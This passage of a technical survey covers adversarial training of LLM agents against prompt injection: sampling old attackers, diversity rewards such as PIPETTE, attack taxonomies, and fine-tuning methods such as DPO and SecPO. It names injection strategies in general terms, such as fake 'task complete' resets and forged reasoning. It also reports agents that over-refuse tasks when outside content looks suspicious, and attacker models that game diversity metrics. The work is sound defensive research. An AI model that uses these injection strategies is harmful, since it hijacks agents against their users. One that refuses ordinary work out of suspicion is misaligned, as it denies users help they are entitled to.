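
Vinyals and colleagues used two versions of $f$. The default, $(1-x)^p$, gives the most weight to the opponents the agent is least likely to beat and none to those it always beats. A larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. They describe this weighting as an approximation to doing well against the worst opponent rather than the average one, which is close to the aim of adversarial training. It also stops the agent from ignoring rare strategies that are very effective against it.

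The second version was $x(1-x)$, which is largest when the agent wins half its games and zero when it wins all or none of them. Vinyals and colleagues used it for struggling agents, because the default could waste games on opponents that were far too strong.

AlphaStar did not use GRPO, but its weights are easy to apply to the earlier example, where $x$ becomes the agent's chance of resisting an attack. Add a fifth class that succeeds 99% of the time, and let $p$ be 1:

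| How the developer divides 1,000 groups | Share for the 30% class | Share for the 99% class | Expected mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 20% | 20% | 250 |
| By $(1-x)$ | 23% | 75% | 274 |
| By $x(1-x)$ | 84% | 4% | 805 |

The first formula does little better than an even split, because it assigns three quarters of the groups to a class that the agent almost never resists. For training with GRPO, "current failures" should therefore mean attacks that succeed only some of the time. The 99% class still needs attention, but demonstrations or easier versions would teach the agent more. A developer can also build a similar priority into the update itself. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss that gives more weight to samples the original model handles insecurely.

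DeepMind tested its choices in a smaller setup, with one map and one pairing of StarCraft's three races. Prioritised sampling produced a stronger player than random sampling, with a rating of 1,273 against 1,143 on the Elo scale, where higher is better. But it made almost no difference to how well the agent could still beat old opponents. Averaged over training, the agent's lowest win rate against any past version was 70% with prioritised sampling and 69% with random sampling. An agent that played only against its latest version had a rating of 1,519, but its lowest win rate was 46%. A mixture of prioritised sampling and play against the latest version had the best rating, 1,540, and a lowest win rate of 71%.

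### Old attacks come back

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article published alongside the paper, explains this forgetting with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock loses to a successor that plays paper. The next version switches to scissors and the one after that goes back to rock, so the agent makes no progress even though each version beats the one before.

An agent that trains only on current failures can cycle in the same way. Suppose it learns to ignore emails that pose as notices from the personnel department, and the developer removes them from training because they no longer work. The developer then trains it against forged invoices. This training changes the same weights that held the earlier lesson, and no remaining example would correct the agent if it began to forget. The developer will not notice the loss because they have stopped measuring the old attack.

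DeepMind guarded against both problems. It kept re-estimating the agent's chances of beating each frozen opponent, and set aside 15% of the main agents' games for past versions they could no longer beat and for opponents trained to exploit them.

*COPA* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompt injection. It trains the defender on one attack variant after another and stores examples of each in a replay buffer so that it can train on them again. Each example has a safe and an unsafe response, and COPA scores it by how strongly the defender prefers the safe one. It replays the examples with the weakest preference most often, and divides the buffer by variant so that no single variant fills it. The trainer has to recalculate the scores as the defender's weights change, because an attack the defender once resisted easily may keep its old score after the defender can no longer resist it.

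*Active Attacks* (2025), which deals with harmful output from chat models, replays earlier attacks only at the end. The developer repeatedly updates the target model so that old attacks stop earning a reward, which forces the attacker to move from easy weaknesses to harder ones. The developer then uses the attacks collected from every round for the final safety training. The finished model therefore doesn't depend on a chain of updates in which later rounds might have erased the effects of earlier ones.

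Replaying old attacks lets training correct forgetting without anyone having to notice it. If an old attack now succeeds 1% of the time, 92% of its groups are unanimous, and GRPO learns nothing from them. But when the agent starts to forget how to resist the attack, more groups become mixed, and training on them corrects the mistake. A few groups per old class would be enough to catch a serious relapse, and the developer could add more when the attack's success rate rises.

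### How ARLAS keeps earlier attackers in play

A developer can store earlier attacker models instead of their attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe one version of this method, ARLAS, in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*. They trained an attacker and an agent from each of two open models, Gemma3 12B and Qwen3 14B. The agent was given made-up private details about its user, such as an address and a password, and carried out tasks on simulated web pages. At every step, the attacker wrote an injection into the page to try to make the agent reveal those details.

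Wang and colleagues first trained both models by imitation, because neither yet succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to work well. They collected 10,000 episodes from larger models in the same families and kept those in which the attacker or the agent achieved its goal. They then switched to GRPO, with 16 episodes for each of 128 tasks, and discarded episodes with an advantage of zero.

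After each round, the researchers saved a copy of the attacker. The agent then trained against attackers drawn at random from all the saved copies, so it kept facing old attacks. The attacker always trained against the latest agent, so it gained nothing from attacks that worked only on earlier versions. Unlike AlphaStar's opponents, every saved attacker was equally likely to be chosen, including early ones that the agent may already have beaten consistently. Episodes in a group shared a task but could involve different attackers, so an episode's advantage probably depended partly on which attacker it drew.

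Wang and colleagues first tested the models on unseen tasks from BrowserGym, the collection of web tasks they had used for training. They measured the attack success rate as the share of episodes in which the agent leaked private information. Later versions of the agent leaked less and completed more tasks against any given attacker. The final ARLAS agent was also safer than agents trained by the competing methods, against every method's attacker. An agent trained against only the latest attacker improved less, which supports training against earlier attackers too. But the attacker improved faster than the agent, so the attack success rate rose over training when both came from the same stage.

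The gains were much smaller on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with tasks and attacks not used in ARLAS training. The attack success rate fell from 6.3% to 5.4% for Gemma and from 1.6% to 1.4% for Qwen. The share of tasks completed rose slightly, from 24.4% to 25.8% for Gemma and from 30.2% to 31.2% for Qwen. Chen and colleagues later cited ARLAS as reporting "little (1%) security gain" on AgentDojo, even though the benchmark's attacks were weak and written in advance. The results support that description, although Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

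Both models already resisted nearly all the attacks, which left little room for a larger gain. Some attacks may also have failed because the models had limited ability, since an agent that completes only a quarter of its tasks may also fail to carry out an attacker's instructions. AgentDojo's attacks therefore seem to have been too weak to show how much ARLAS had helped.

Wang and colleagues also use AgentDojo to argue that the population of old attackers is critical. When Gemma trained without it, attacks on Gemma succeeded 6.6% of the time, slightly more often than before training. However, an adapted version of an earlier method called SPAG reached the same 5.4% as ARLAS without using old attackers. SPAG also had a different training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the old attackers.

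*CoER* offers better evidence that old attackers are useful. It trains an attacker and a defender against past opponents, then uses the saved attackers to create situations in which teacher models demonstrate safe behaviour. With the same teachers, amount of data and number of training updates, demonstrations built with the saved attackers improved the results. So did starting from a defender that had already trained against past opponents, and the combination worked best. Across seven sets of tasks, adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defender, succeeded 0.22% of the time on average. However, the attacker and defender were built on the same base model, so an attacker built on a different model might find weaknesses that this one missed because it shared them.

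### Impossible tasks and faulty graders

A sampler that prioritizes failures will also select tasks that nobody could complete. Wang and colleagues found that some BrowserGym tasks were unsolvable because the text version of the page left out information the agent needed. An agent fails such a task every time, so AlphaStar's default formula would give it the highest possible priority. Wang and colleagues kept only tasks that a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, completed more than 20% of the time. This filter is easy to apply, but it also removes solvable tasks that are too hard for the larger model.

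Grading errors are harder to remove because they look like rare failures. Suppose the agent has learned to resist an attack class completely, but the grader wrongly records a failure in 1% of rollouts. Then 7.7% of the class's groups are mixed, the same share as if the attack worked 1% of the time. If this were true of the three rare classes in the earlier example, training on any of their roughly 58 mixed groups would penalize the agent for correct behavior.

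GRPO magnifies these errors. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when correct rollouts are rare in a group, each gets a large advantage, equal to the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts. Rare failures likewise get large negative advantages. A rollout wrongly graded as the only failure in a group of eight has an advantage of −2.65, and in a group of 64 it has −7.94. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes how, as a model becomes more accurate during training, most advantages shrink towards zero while the few remaining failures get increasingly large negative ones.

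Grading errors also make up a growing share of the recorded failures as the agent improves. A 1% error rate hardly matters when an attack succeeds 30% of the time, but when the attack succeeds 1% of the time, about half of the recorded failures are false. In an extreme case, Wallace and colleagues replayed human-written attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6 and recorded only one success, which a person then inspected and found to be a grading mistake.

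A trainer can limit the damage by capping the advantage of any single rollout, or by leaving out the division by $\sigma$, which keeps every advantage between −1 and 1. But the division also helps a model learn from its rare successes on hard problems. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of problems reached 99% with the division and 88% without it.

The developer can also cap each attack class's share of training, and have a person inspect any class that stays a high priority without the agent improving against it. The cap must apply to classes rather than individual attacks, since thousands of rewordings of one trick could otherwise take up most of the training. He et al. found that extra successes from a single strategy added no robustness.

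### When the agent distrusts everything

An agent that meets an attack in every training task may learn to treat all outside content as hostile. The defender's reward discourages it from giving up, but doesn't teach it when to follow an instruction in a web page or email. If every such instruction comes from an attacker, ignoring them all always works during training, and the agent then ignores the installation steps its user asked it to follow.

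He et al. point out that a single reward for the whole rollout also doesn't show which tokens caused a failure. They warn that agents trained this way can learn to stop or refuse whenever outside data looks suspicious. Chen et al. report what looks like the same behaviour in Anthropic's Opus 5.0. It completed 70.0% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark where the agent often has to change its plans because of what it reads. GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%, and even Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model with no added defence, completed 71.7%. Chen et al. attribute much of Opus's shortfall to excessive refusals, but they don't establish that adversarial training caused the refusals.

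ARLAS is a partial counterexample. Its agent faced an injection at every step of reinforcement learning, yet on unattacked BrowserGym tasks it did about as well as a version trained without attacks. The reward for completing tasks probably helped. But if those pages seldom contained instructions the agent was supposed to follow, the test would not show much about whether it had become too suspicious of such instructions.

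The usual remedy is to mix in clean tasks, including some that the agent can complete only by following instructions in a document or message. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks alongside a wide range of ordinary tasks. Clean tasks, like replayed attacks, affect training only when the attempts in a group have mixed results. While the agent completes them every time, they change nothing. Once it starts refusing some of them, groups contain both successes and refusals, and training pushes the agent back towards doing the work.

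## Covering kinds of attack rather than counting successes

To cap each attack class's share of training, a developer has to know which attacks belong to the same class. Suppose one automated attacker hijacks an agent with 5,000 emails, all of which falsely state that the user's task is finished and a new one has begun. Another attacker finds only 500 emails that work, but they are split evenly among ten strategies, including the first attacker's. Some are disguised as system notices, and others present the attacker's goal as an item on the user's to-do list. The first attacker has ten times as many successes, but an agent that learned to resist all 5,000 of its emails could still fall for the other nine strategies.

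If the possible attacks in task $t$ divide into classes $\mathcal{A}_1(t),\dots,\mathcal{A}_m(t)$, the inner part of the training objective becomes

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(t)} L(\theta,t,a)=\max_{k}\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_k(t)} L(\theta,t,a).$$

An outsider needs only one class of attack that still works. Training on one class lowers one of the $m$ losses that the outer maximum compares. Unless the resistance carries over to other classes, the worst-case loss cannot fall below the loss on the next-worst class.

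### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker rewarded only for success gets the same reward for its thousandth success with one trick as for its first success with a new one, and new tricks usually fail at first. Reinforcement learning makes whatever worked more probable, so the attacker tries alternatives less and less often, which leads to mode collapse.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how the variety of attacks changed over three training runs. The attacks were jailbreaks of a chat model rather than prompt injections, and the defender trained alongside the attacker. At the start, the attacker's first attempt succeeded on at most 4% of the test requests. After 24 updates it succeeded on 58% to 85%, but the attacks it wrote for any one request had become 37% to 39% less varied. In one run, 79% of the successful attacks presented the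 request as fiction or a hypothetical. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which may exaggerate the loss of variety, but variety fell in all three runs.

### Why measures of wording miss this

Developers of automated attackers have tried to address this problem by rewarding variety. RL-Hammer, an attacker trained with GRPO, has optional rewards for attacks that share few word sequences or have distant embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The attacker in *PISmith* (2026) earns a bonus for token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

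An attacker can raise all of these measures without changing its strategy. According to He and colleagues, RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied the diversity rewards by changing capitalization and wording, or by putting irrelevant text in front of the same attack. PISmith reduces its entropy bonus once attacks succeed often enough, which weakens the incentive to explore when the attacker has found an attack it can repeat.

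The embedding of a whole attack also depends heavily on the attack's subject. Two emails that falsely say the user's task is finished may share almost no words if one concerns an invoice and the other a calendar. Two emails that request the same bank transfer share the payee, the account number and the amount, even if one is written as a system notice and the other as an item on a to-do list. An embedding may therefore place the first pair far apart and the second pair close together, although a developer looking for weaknesses would want the opposite.

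OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* scored the variety of whole attacks separately from the variety of their style. A model prompted to write injections scored 0.23 for overall variety and 0.78 for variety of style, and 2% of its attacks succeeded. After one form of reinforcement learning, 32% succeeded. The overall score hardly changed, at 0.21, probably because the attacks still had varied goals, but the style score fell to 0.56.

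Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, grouped 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks by embedding and compared the groups with labels for how each attack is built. They scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary embedding scored 0.36. Instructing the embedding model to represent how the text was built, rather than the request it contained, raised the score to 0.51. Even then, templates from different benchmarks that used identical techniques landed in the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs, because each benchmark has its own wording.

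Tava's runs show a similar mismatch. By the end, all three had lost nearly the same amount of embedding variety, yet the fiction-or-hypothetical strategy accounted for 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another. An automatic labeller assigned the strategies, so these shares are approximate, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Embeddings are good at finding near-copies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a study of a public competition, used them to look for attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes. It found five clusters, four of which each came from a single participant reusing a template. Penalising an attacker model for similar wording can also help it somewhat. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that the penalty slightly lowered success within the attacker's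 training domain and raised it outside, although training collapsed with some settings.

### More successes, weaker training data

He and colleagues tested whether the attacker with more successes produces better training data. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith for 250 steps each on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, each combining something the user wants with something the attacker wants. The targets were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, and they kept every injection that worked at any point in the run. They then trained each model on each attacker's collection, both by reinforcement learning and by supervised training, in which the model imitates recorded correct behaviour.

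The researchers tested the trained agents on 40 task pairs from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks not used in training. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers separating one speaker from another in a chat. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, are adaptive and try up to about 250 versions of an attack on each pair. The researchers took the highest of the three attack success rates as the worst case.

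| Model and training method | Training pairs broken by RL-Hammer | Training pairs broken by PISmith | Worst-case ASR after RL-Hammer's attacks | Worst-case ASR after PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 33.39% | 68.75% | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 33.39% | 68.75% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.18% | 27.32% | 25.0% | 27.5% |
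| Llama-8B, supervised | 25.18% | 27.32% | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith broke more training pairs on both models and collected more injections, 7,132 versus 4,282 on Qwen3-4B. Yet training on its attacks produced the less robust agent in three of the four comparisons, all except supervised training on Qwen3-4B.

With 40 test pairs, each pair is worth 2.5 percentage points. The exception is therefore a difference of one pair, as is the result for Llama-8B after reinforcement learning. The supervised result for Llama-8B is a difference of two pairs. Only the first row shows a large gap, 19 pairs against 11, and even this is slightly under two standard errors, assuming the two sets of results are independent. The study gives good reason to doubt that more successes mean better training data, but it doesn't establish that PISmith's data are worse.

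The same four researchers had already trained Qwen3-4B on a set of fixed attacks plus those found by one such attacker, RL-Hammer (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*). RL-Hammer's attacks had concentrated on two templates. After training, the average success rate of unseen static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but one unseen family's rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Training on this narrow collection left at least one weakness open and may have made it worse.

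### Rewarding strategies the attacker has not used

PIPETTE addresses this by comparing descriptions of how attacks work instead of the attacks themselves. Whenever an injection succeeds, a small language model writes one or more records. Each record names a strategy, quotes the words that carry it out, and explains how they redirect the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. The invoice email and the calendar email from the earlier example should get nearly the same explanation.

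Thousands of explanations still contain many near-duplicates, and some describe mixtures of strategies. He and colleagues therefore turn each explanation into an embedding and look for a small set of basic strategies from which all the explanations can be approximately rebuilt. This is called dictionary learning:

$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\,\lVert X-D\,\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\,\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

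Each column of $X$ is the embedding of one explanation. The 32 columns of $D$, each of length at most 1, are the basic strategies. Each column of $\Gamma$ gives the weight of each basic strategy in one explanation. The first term measures how badly the weighted mixtures reproduce the explanations. The second, scaled by $\alpha$, penalises the total weight so that each explanation uses only a few strategies. A language model then names and describes each strategy using the records most closely associated with it. One strategy it named was to claim that the current task is complete and then reset the agent's instructions.

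To score a new attack, the system writes its records, finds the five dictionary strategies that best match each record, and gives their descriptions to a larger language model. This grader breaks the attack's strategy into components, counts the critical ones double, and rates from 1 to 5 how much of the strategy the known ones cover. The system rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1 and averages them over the records to get the explainability score $E$. A reworded copy of an old attack should score close to 1 and an unfamiliar strategy close to 0.

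The attacker then earns an extra reward,

$$r_{\text{coverage}}=G\,(1-E),$$

where $G$ is 1 if the attack achieved its goal and 0 if it failed. A successful attack with $E=0.25$ earns 0.75, and a successful copy with $E=1$ earns nothing extra. A failed attack earns nothing however original it is, so the attacker can't profit from writing nonsense. OpenAI had described this danger in introducing its own earlier work on varied attacks, noting that automated attackers tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that don't work.

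The attacker keeps its ordinary reward for success, and the system calculates a separate advantage for each reward before combining them. Keeping them separate matters once the attacker has found a reliable trick. Suppose all six attacks in a group succeed, five by the old trick and one by a new strategy with $E=0.25$. The success reward is the same for all six, so it gives each an advantage of zero. On the coverage reward, the new attack has an advantage of 2.24 and each of the others −0.45, so training still pushes the attacker towards the new strategy.

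If the dictionary stayed fixed, the attacker could find one strategy missing from it and collect the reward for that strategy forever. PIPETTE therefore rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, after which repeating the strategy earns little. It also keeps the old records, because a dictionary built only from recent attacks would omit earlier strategies. The attacker could then return to those strategies and earn the novelty reward again, cycling as AlphaStar's opponents did. PIPETTE adds only records with a score below 0.5 to the old ones, since thousands of copies of one trick would otherwise dominate the reconstruction error and use up the 32 places.

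### What the PIPETTE results support

He and colleagues repeated the experiment with attacks from PIPETTE's attacker. The worst-case success rate after reinforcement learning was 20.0% on Qwen3-4B and 10.0% on Llama-8B. After supervised training it was 2.5% and 5.0%, though supervised training also reduced both models' benign utility. In each of the four settings, the rate was three to six test pairs lower than with the better of the two earlier attackers. No single gap is decisive with so few pairs, but all four favor PIPETTE's attacker.

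PIPETTE's attacker also broke the most training pairs, 70.54% on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama-8B. So an attacker with a high success rate in training can still produce useful data, but the rate doesn't measure how varied the data are.

It is harder to tell whether the variety of strategies caused the improvement. PIPETTE's collections were larger, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama-8B. Its attacker also worked on twelve task pairs at each step, while the other two attackers worked on four. Over 250 steps, that is about five visits per training pair for PIPETTE and fewer than two for the others. The agents may have become more robust partly because they saw attacks in more situations. *PISmith* reports that training its attacker on three sets of tasks instead of one, with three times as many examples, raised the attacker's single-attempt success rate from 87% to 99%, so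 the range of tasks can matter too. He and colleagues acknowledge these differences and don't present strategy coverage as the sole cause.

A comparison in the earlier paper comes closer to isolating the reward's effect. He and colleagues ran RL-Hammer with and without a similar dictionary reward, and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate against these defenders rose from 20.0% in the first phase to 25.0% in the last. With the reward, it fell from 50.0% to 20.0%. The trends favour the reward, but ChatInject's success rate in the run that used it started 30 points higher and ended only five points lower than in the run without it.

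The researchers also checked directly for collapse by building dictionaries from each attacker's accumulated successes and measuring how well these explained ChatInject's attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stagnated or declined after the first two dictionaries, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This fits the idea that the two earlier attackers had stopped finding new strategies, but ChatInject is only one family of attacks.

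The score depends on a language model's judgement, which nobody has compared with human judgement. If the grader mistakes new strategies for old ones, they go unrewarded. The attacker can also earn rewards by rewording old attacks if the grader mistakes those for new ones, and this is the problem the method was meant to fix. Over thousands of attempts, the attacker might also learn what makes an old attack look new to this grader.

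Language models can sort attacks well when they choose from a fixed list of labels. In a test by Damianakis and Psounis, Claude Opus 5.5's labels for 300 examples matched those of one of the researchers with an F1 score (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.97 for broad classes and 0.92 for specific techniques. But choosing from a list is easier than judging novelty, and PIPETTE's grader, Qwen3-14B, is a much smaller model. A developer using the method could have people check a sample of the attacks that earned the highest coverage rewards.

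### Deciding that a class is new

OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent because of a "new class" of attacks, but its post doesn't define a class. OpenAI judged whether attacks were new by comparing them with its human red teaming and outside reports, so the judgment depends on how thoroughly someone has searched those reports.

The fake chain-of-thought attack illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red calls it a novel class of attack. Yet *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper on an earlier public competition, had already listed "Faux Reasoning", text that imitates a model's private reasoning, among the most common successful strategies. Damianakis and Psounis treat forged reasoning as one form of a broader class, in which the attacker's text imitates a trusted part of the conversation.

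Whether the agent already resists an attack matters more for training than whether anyone has described the attack before. For example, nearly all of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.1. After OpenAI trained against such attacks, their success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was below 10%.

A developer can test whether suspected new attacks need their own training examples by running them against a checkpoint that has learned to resist a known class. If they mostly fail, they probably exploit the weakness that training has already reduced. If they succeed, the developer needs to add examples of them to training, regardless of what the attacks are called. The result depends on the checkpoint, because another model may have learned a broader or narrower lesson from the same examples.

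Damianakis and Psounis propose a stricter standard for adding a class to a public classification of attacks. They divide attacks into six classes by what the attacker changes: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how readable it is to a filter, the reason given for obeying, the imagined situation, or the form of the reply. The classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. A seventh class would need a mechanism that none of the six covers and none of their techniques could express. It would also have to appear in at least three independent public sources and require a different kind of defence.

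The three-source requirement keeps a shared vocabulary stable, but it would be a poor rule for a developer's training loop, because an internal attacker is supposed to find weaknesses before they appear in any public source. The developer can add such a discovery to training immediately under a provisional label, and reclassify it later if it fits an existing class.

A fixed classification makes gaps easy to see. Damianakis and Psounis found attempts to disguise the text in only 5% of benchmark templates, but in 69% of a sample from a competition where people attacked a defended email assistant. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) uses a grid of nine risk categories and twelve strategies to track the attacks it generates, and its first 500 successes covered every category and every strategy. But the grid can't reveal a strategy outside those twelve, whereas PIPETTE's dictionary can add one if the attacker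 happens to find it and the grader recognises it as new.

### Classes that are too broad or too narrow

If a class is too broad, its average success rate hides the attacks that still work. Suppose a developer puts every message that claims authority into one class. Nine tenths of the examples are blunt commands that succeed 1% of the time, and the rest are convincing personnel notices that succeed 30% of the time. The class then has a success rate of 3.9%, and the developer may move on. A sampler that chooses classes by success rate would undersample the notices for the same reason, even though the agent could learn most from them.

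If classes are too narrow, one trick can still dominate the training. Suppose each of 1,000 rewordings of one trick counts as its own class, alongside nine other strategies with one class each. Dividing the training equally among classes then gives that trick 99% of it. A test on held-out classes also becomes too easy, since the agent may have trained on nearly the same attack under another label.

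Six classes are few enough to check one by one, but each is too broad to guide training by itself. Damianakis and Psounis intend red teaming and adversarial training to work at the level of techniques and sub-techniques. In PIPETTE, the level of detail depends partly on the number of dictionary entries, because different strategies have to share a description when there are few entries, and variations of one strategy can be separated when there are more. He et al. considered 16, 32 and 64 entries and chose 32. A developer with another agent would have to make that choice again, and could use the checkpoint test to see whether two entries need separate training.

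## Updating the model without making it less useful

Once the developer has collected working attacks, they use them to adjust the agent's weights. Several methods can do this. They differ in how much ordinary work the agent can still do afterwards, but all of them start from pairs of inputs. In the resignation example, the clean input $x$ is the request for an out-of-office reply together with an ordinary inbox, and the injected input $\tilde{x}$ is the same request with the malicious email in the inbox. The developer has both versions because they added the injection, whereas a deployed agent sees only one.

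In the formulas below, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model $\pi$ gives answer $y$ to input $x$.

### Copying the clean run

The simplest method is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, which trains the agent to repeat a successful recorded run of the clean task when the injection is present. If $a_1,\dots,a_T$ are the recorded steps and $\tilde{h}_t$ is the prompt before step $t$ with the injection in it, the loss is

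$$L_{\text{imitation}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid \tilde{h}_t).$$

This is cheap, because one recorded run can serve for many attacks on the same task and the agent doesn't have to run during training. But it can badly damage the agent's ordinary work. He and colleagues measured benign utility on the 97 clean tasks of AgentDojo, before and after training on each of the three attack collections they compared. They tried both imitation and reinforcement learning with a reward for the whole run:

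| Attacks used in training | Qwen3-4B, imitation | Qwen3-4B, whole-run reward | Llama-8B, imitation | Llama-8B, whole-run reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.86% | 61.86% | 40.21% | 40.21% |
| RL-Hammer | 49.48% | 54.64% | 15.46% | 29.90% |
| PISmith | 53.61% | 60.82% | 16.49% | 25.77% |
| PIPETTE | 58.76% | 59.79% | 29.90% | 35.05% |

Llama-8B completed 39 tasks before training and only 15 or 16 after imitation training on the two earlier attack sets, even though the training data also included clean runs. He et al. think this probably happened because a recorded run gives the agent no feedback once it departs from the record. If the agent opens a different email first, for instance, no example shows it what to do next. If it has also become inclined to stop whenever it reads something phrased as a command, nothing in the training corrects that.

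Imitation's worst-case attack success rates may be lower partly because the agent became less capable. An agent that completes 15% of its user's tasks will probably fail at many of the attacker's too.

Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, looked for side effects on questions unrelated to attacks. They trained copies of Gemma-4-12B on the same 5,000 injected runs with different objectives. They then fed each copy the original model's answers to 500 ordinary questions and measured how much its probabilities for the next token differed from the original's. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Imitation and preference training, which the next part describes, both moved the model measurably away from the original, and longer training moved it further.

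Their own method, self-distillation, hardly moved it. It imitates the original model's probabilities for the next token instead of a single recorded token:

$$L_{\text{distil}}=\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot\mid h_i)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h'_i)\bigr).$$

Here $h_i$ is the clean text before position $i$, and $h'_i$ is either the same clean text or its injected version. Ordinary imitation makes the recorded word more probable and all the others less probable, including words that would have worked just as well. Matching the original model's probabilities preserves the relative probabilities of these words. With this method, the divergence on the ordinary questions was 0.0010, 44 times lower than with imitation and 29 times lower than with preference training.

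On AgentDojo, self-distillation reduced the attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0% and lowered benign utility by one percentage point. SecAlign++, a preference-trained defence, was equally robust but lowered benign utility by seven points. Dhouib and colleagues don't claim to have shown that drift in the probabilities causes the loss of utility. They also used static attacks, so the 1.0% is weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts.

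Reasoning models make imitation more expensive, because a recorded answer can include thousands of tokens of working notes. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, train without recorded answers. They compare hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. They use only the last tokens before the answer begins, typically about six. These are formatting markers, so they are the same in the clean and injected prompts:

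$$L_{\text{activation}}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\bigl\lVert h_\theta(\tilde{x})[\ell,t]-h_0(x)[\ell,t]\bigr\rVert^2$$

The sums run over the layers $\ell$ and the shared tokens $t$, and $h_0$ and $h_\theta$ are the hidden states of the original model and the model being trained. If the states match, the model starts reasoning from the state it would have been in without the injection.

Shah and colleagues compared activation training, which matches hidden states, with imitation on five reasoning models. Against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, activation training was the better defence on four of them, though neither method was effective on one of those four, Gemma-4-E4B. On GPT-OSS-20B, the better method depended on the attack. Attacks from one static benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time after imitation and 29.6% after activation training, but the trained attacker succeeded 57.4%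 of the time after imitation and 37.0% after activation training. Activation training tended to reduce utility slightly more. All of these tests used single prompts without tools, so they don't show how activation training works when an injection arrives in the middle of an agent's run.

### Preferring the safe answer to the hijacked one

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same injected input. The safe answer $y^+$ does what the user asked, and the hijacked answer $y^-$ does what the attacker asked. Training makes the first more probable relative to the second:

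$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m_{\text{DPO}}),\qquad m_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid\tilde{x})}{\pi_0(y^+\mid\tilde{x})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid\tilde{x})}{\pi_0(y^-\mid\tilde{x})}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin $m_{\text{DPO}}$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the safe answer, and the constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the original. Like imitation, the method needs only recorded answers. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence built with DPO and fixed attack templates, kept nearly all of the original models' usefulness, but adaptive attacks still succeeded most of the time.

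Chen and colleagues trace part of this weakness to the two denominators. DPO is equivalent, under some assumptions, to maximising a reward $r$ while paying a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The best possible model under that arrangement is

$$\pi^*(y\mid\tilde{x})\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid\tilde{x})\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

Training can therefore only multiply the odds the reference model already assigns. In DPO, the reference is the original model given the injected input, and that model often follows the injected instructions.

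Suppose that after reading the malicious email, the original model sends the resignation letter 90% of the time and writes the out-of-office reply the other 10%. If the reward multiplies the odds of the reply by 100, from 1:9 to 100:9, the model that best balances the reward against the penalty still sends the letter about 8% of the time. The penalty is there to keep the model useful, but here it also preserves part of the weakness that training is meant to remove.

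SecPO, the loss that Chen and colleagues propose, uses a better reference. They begin by describing an ideal model. It would be secure, so an injection would make no difference to its answers: $\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})=\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot\mid x)$. It would also be as useful as the original model, so it would treat clean inputs the same way: $\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot\mid x)=\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)$. Together these give

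$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})=\pi_0(\cdot\mid x).$$

Nobody has the ideal model, but during training the developer can compute its answer to any injected input by giving the original model the clean version. SecPO puts these probabilities in the denominators and leaves the rest of DPO as it was:

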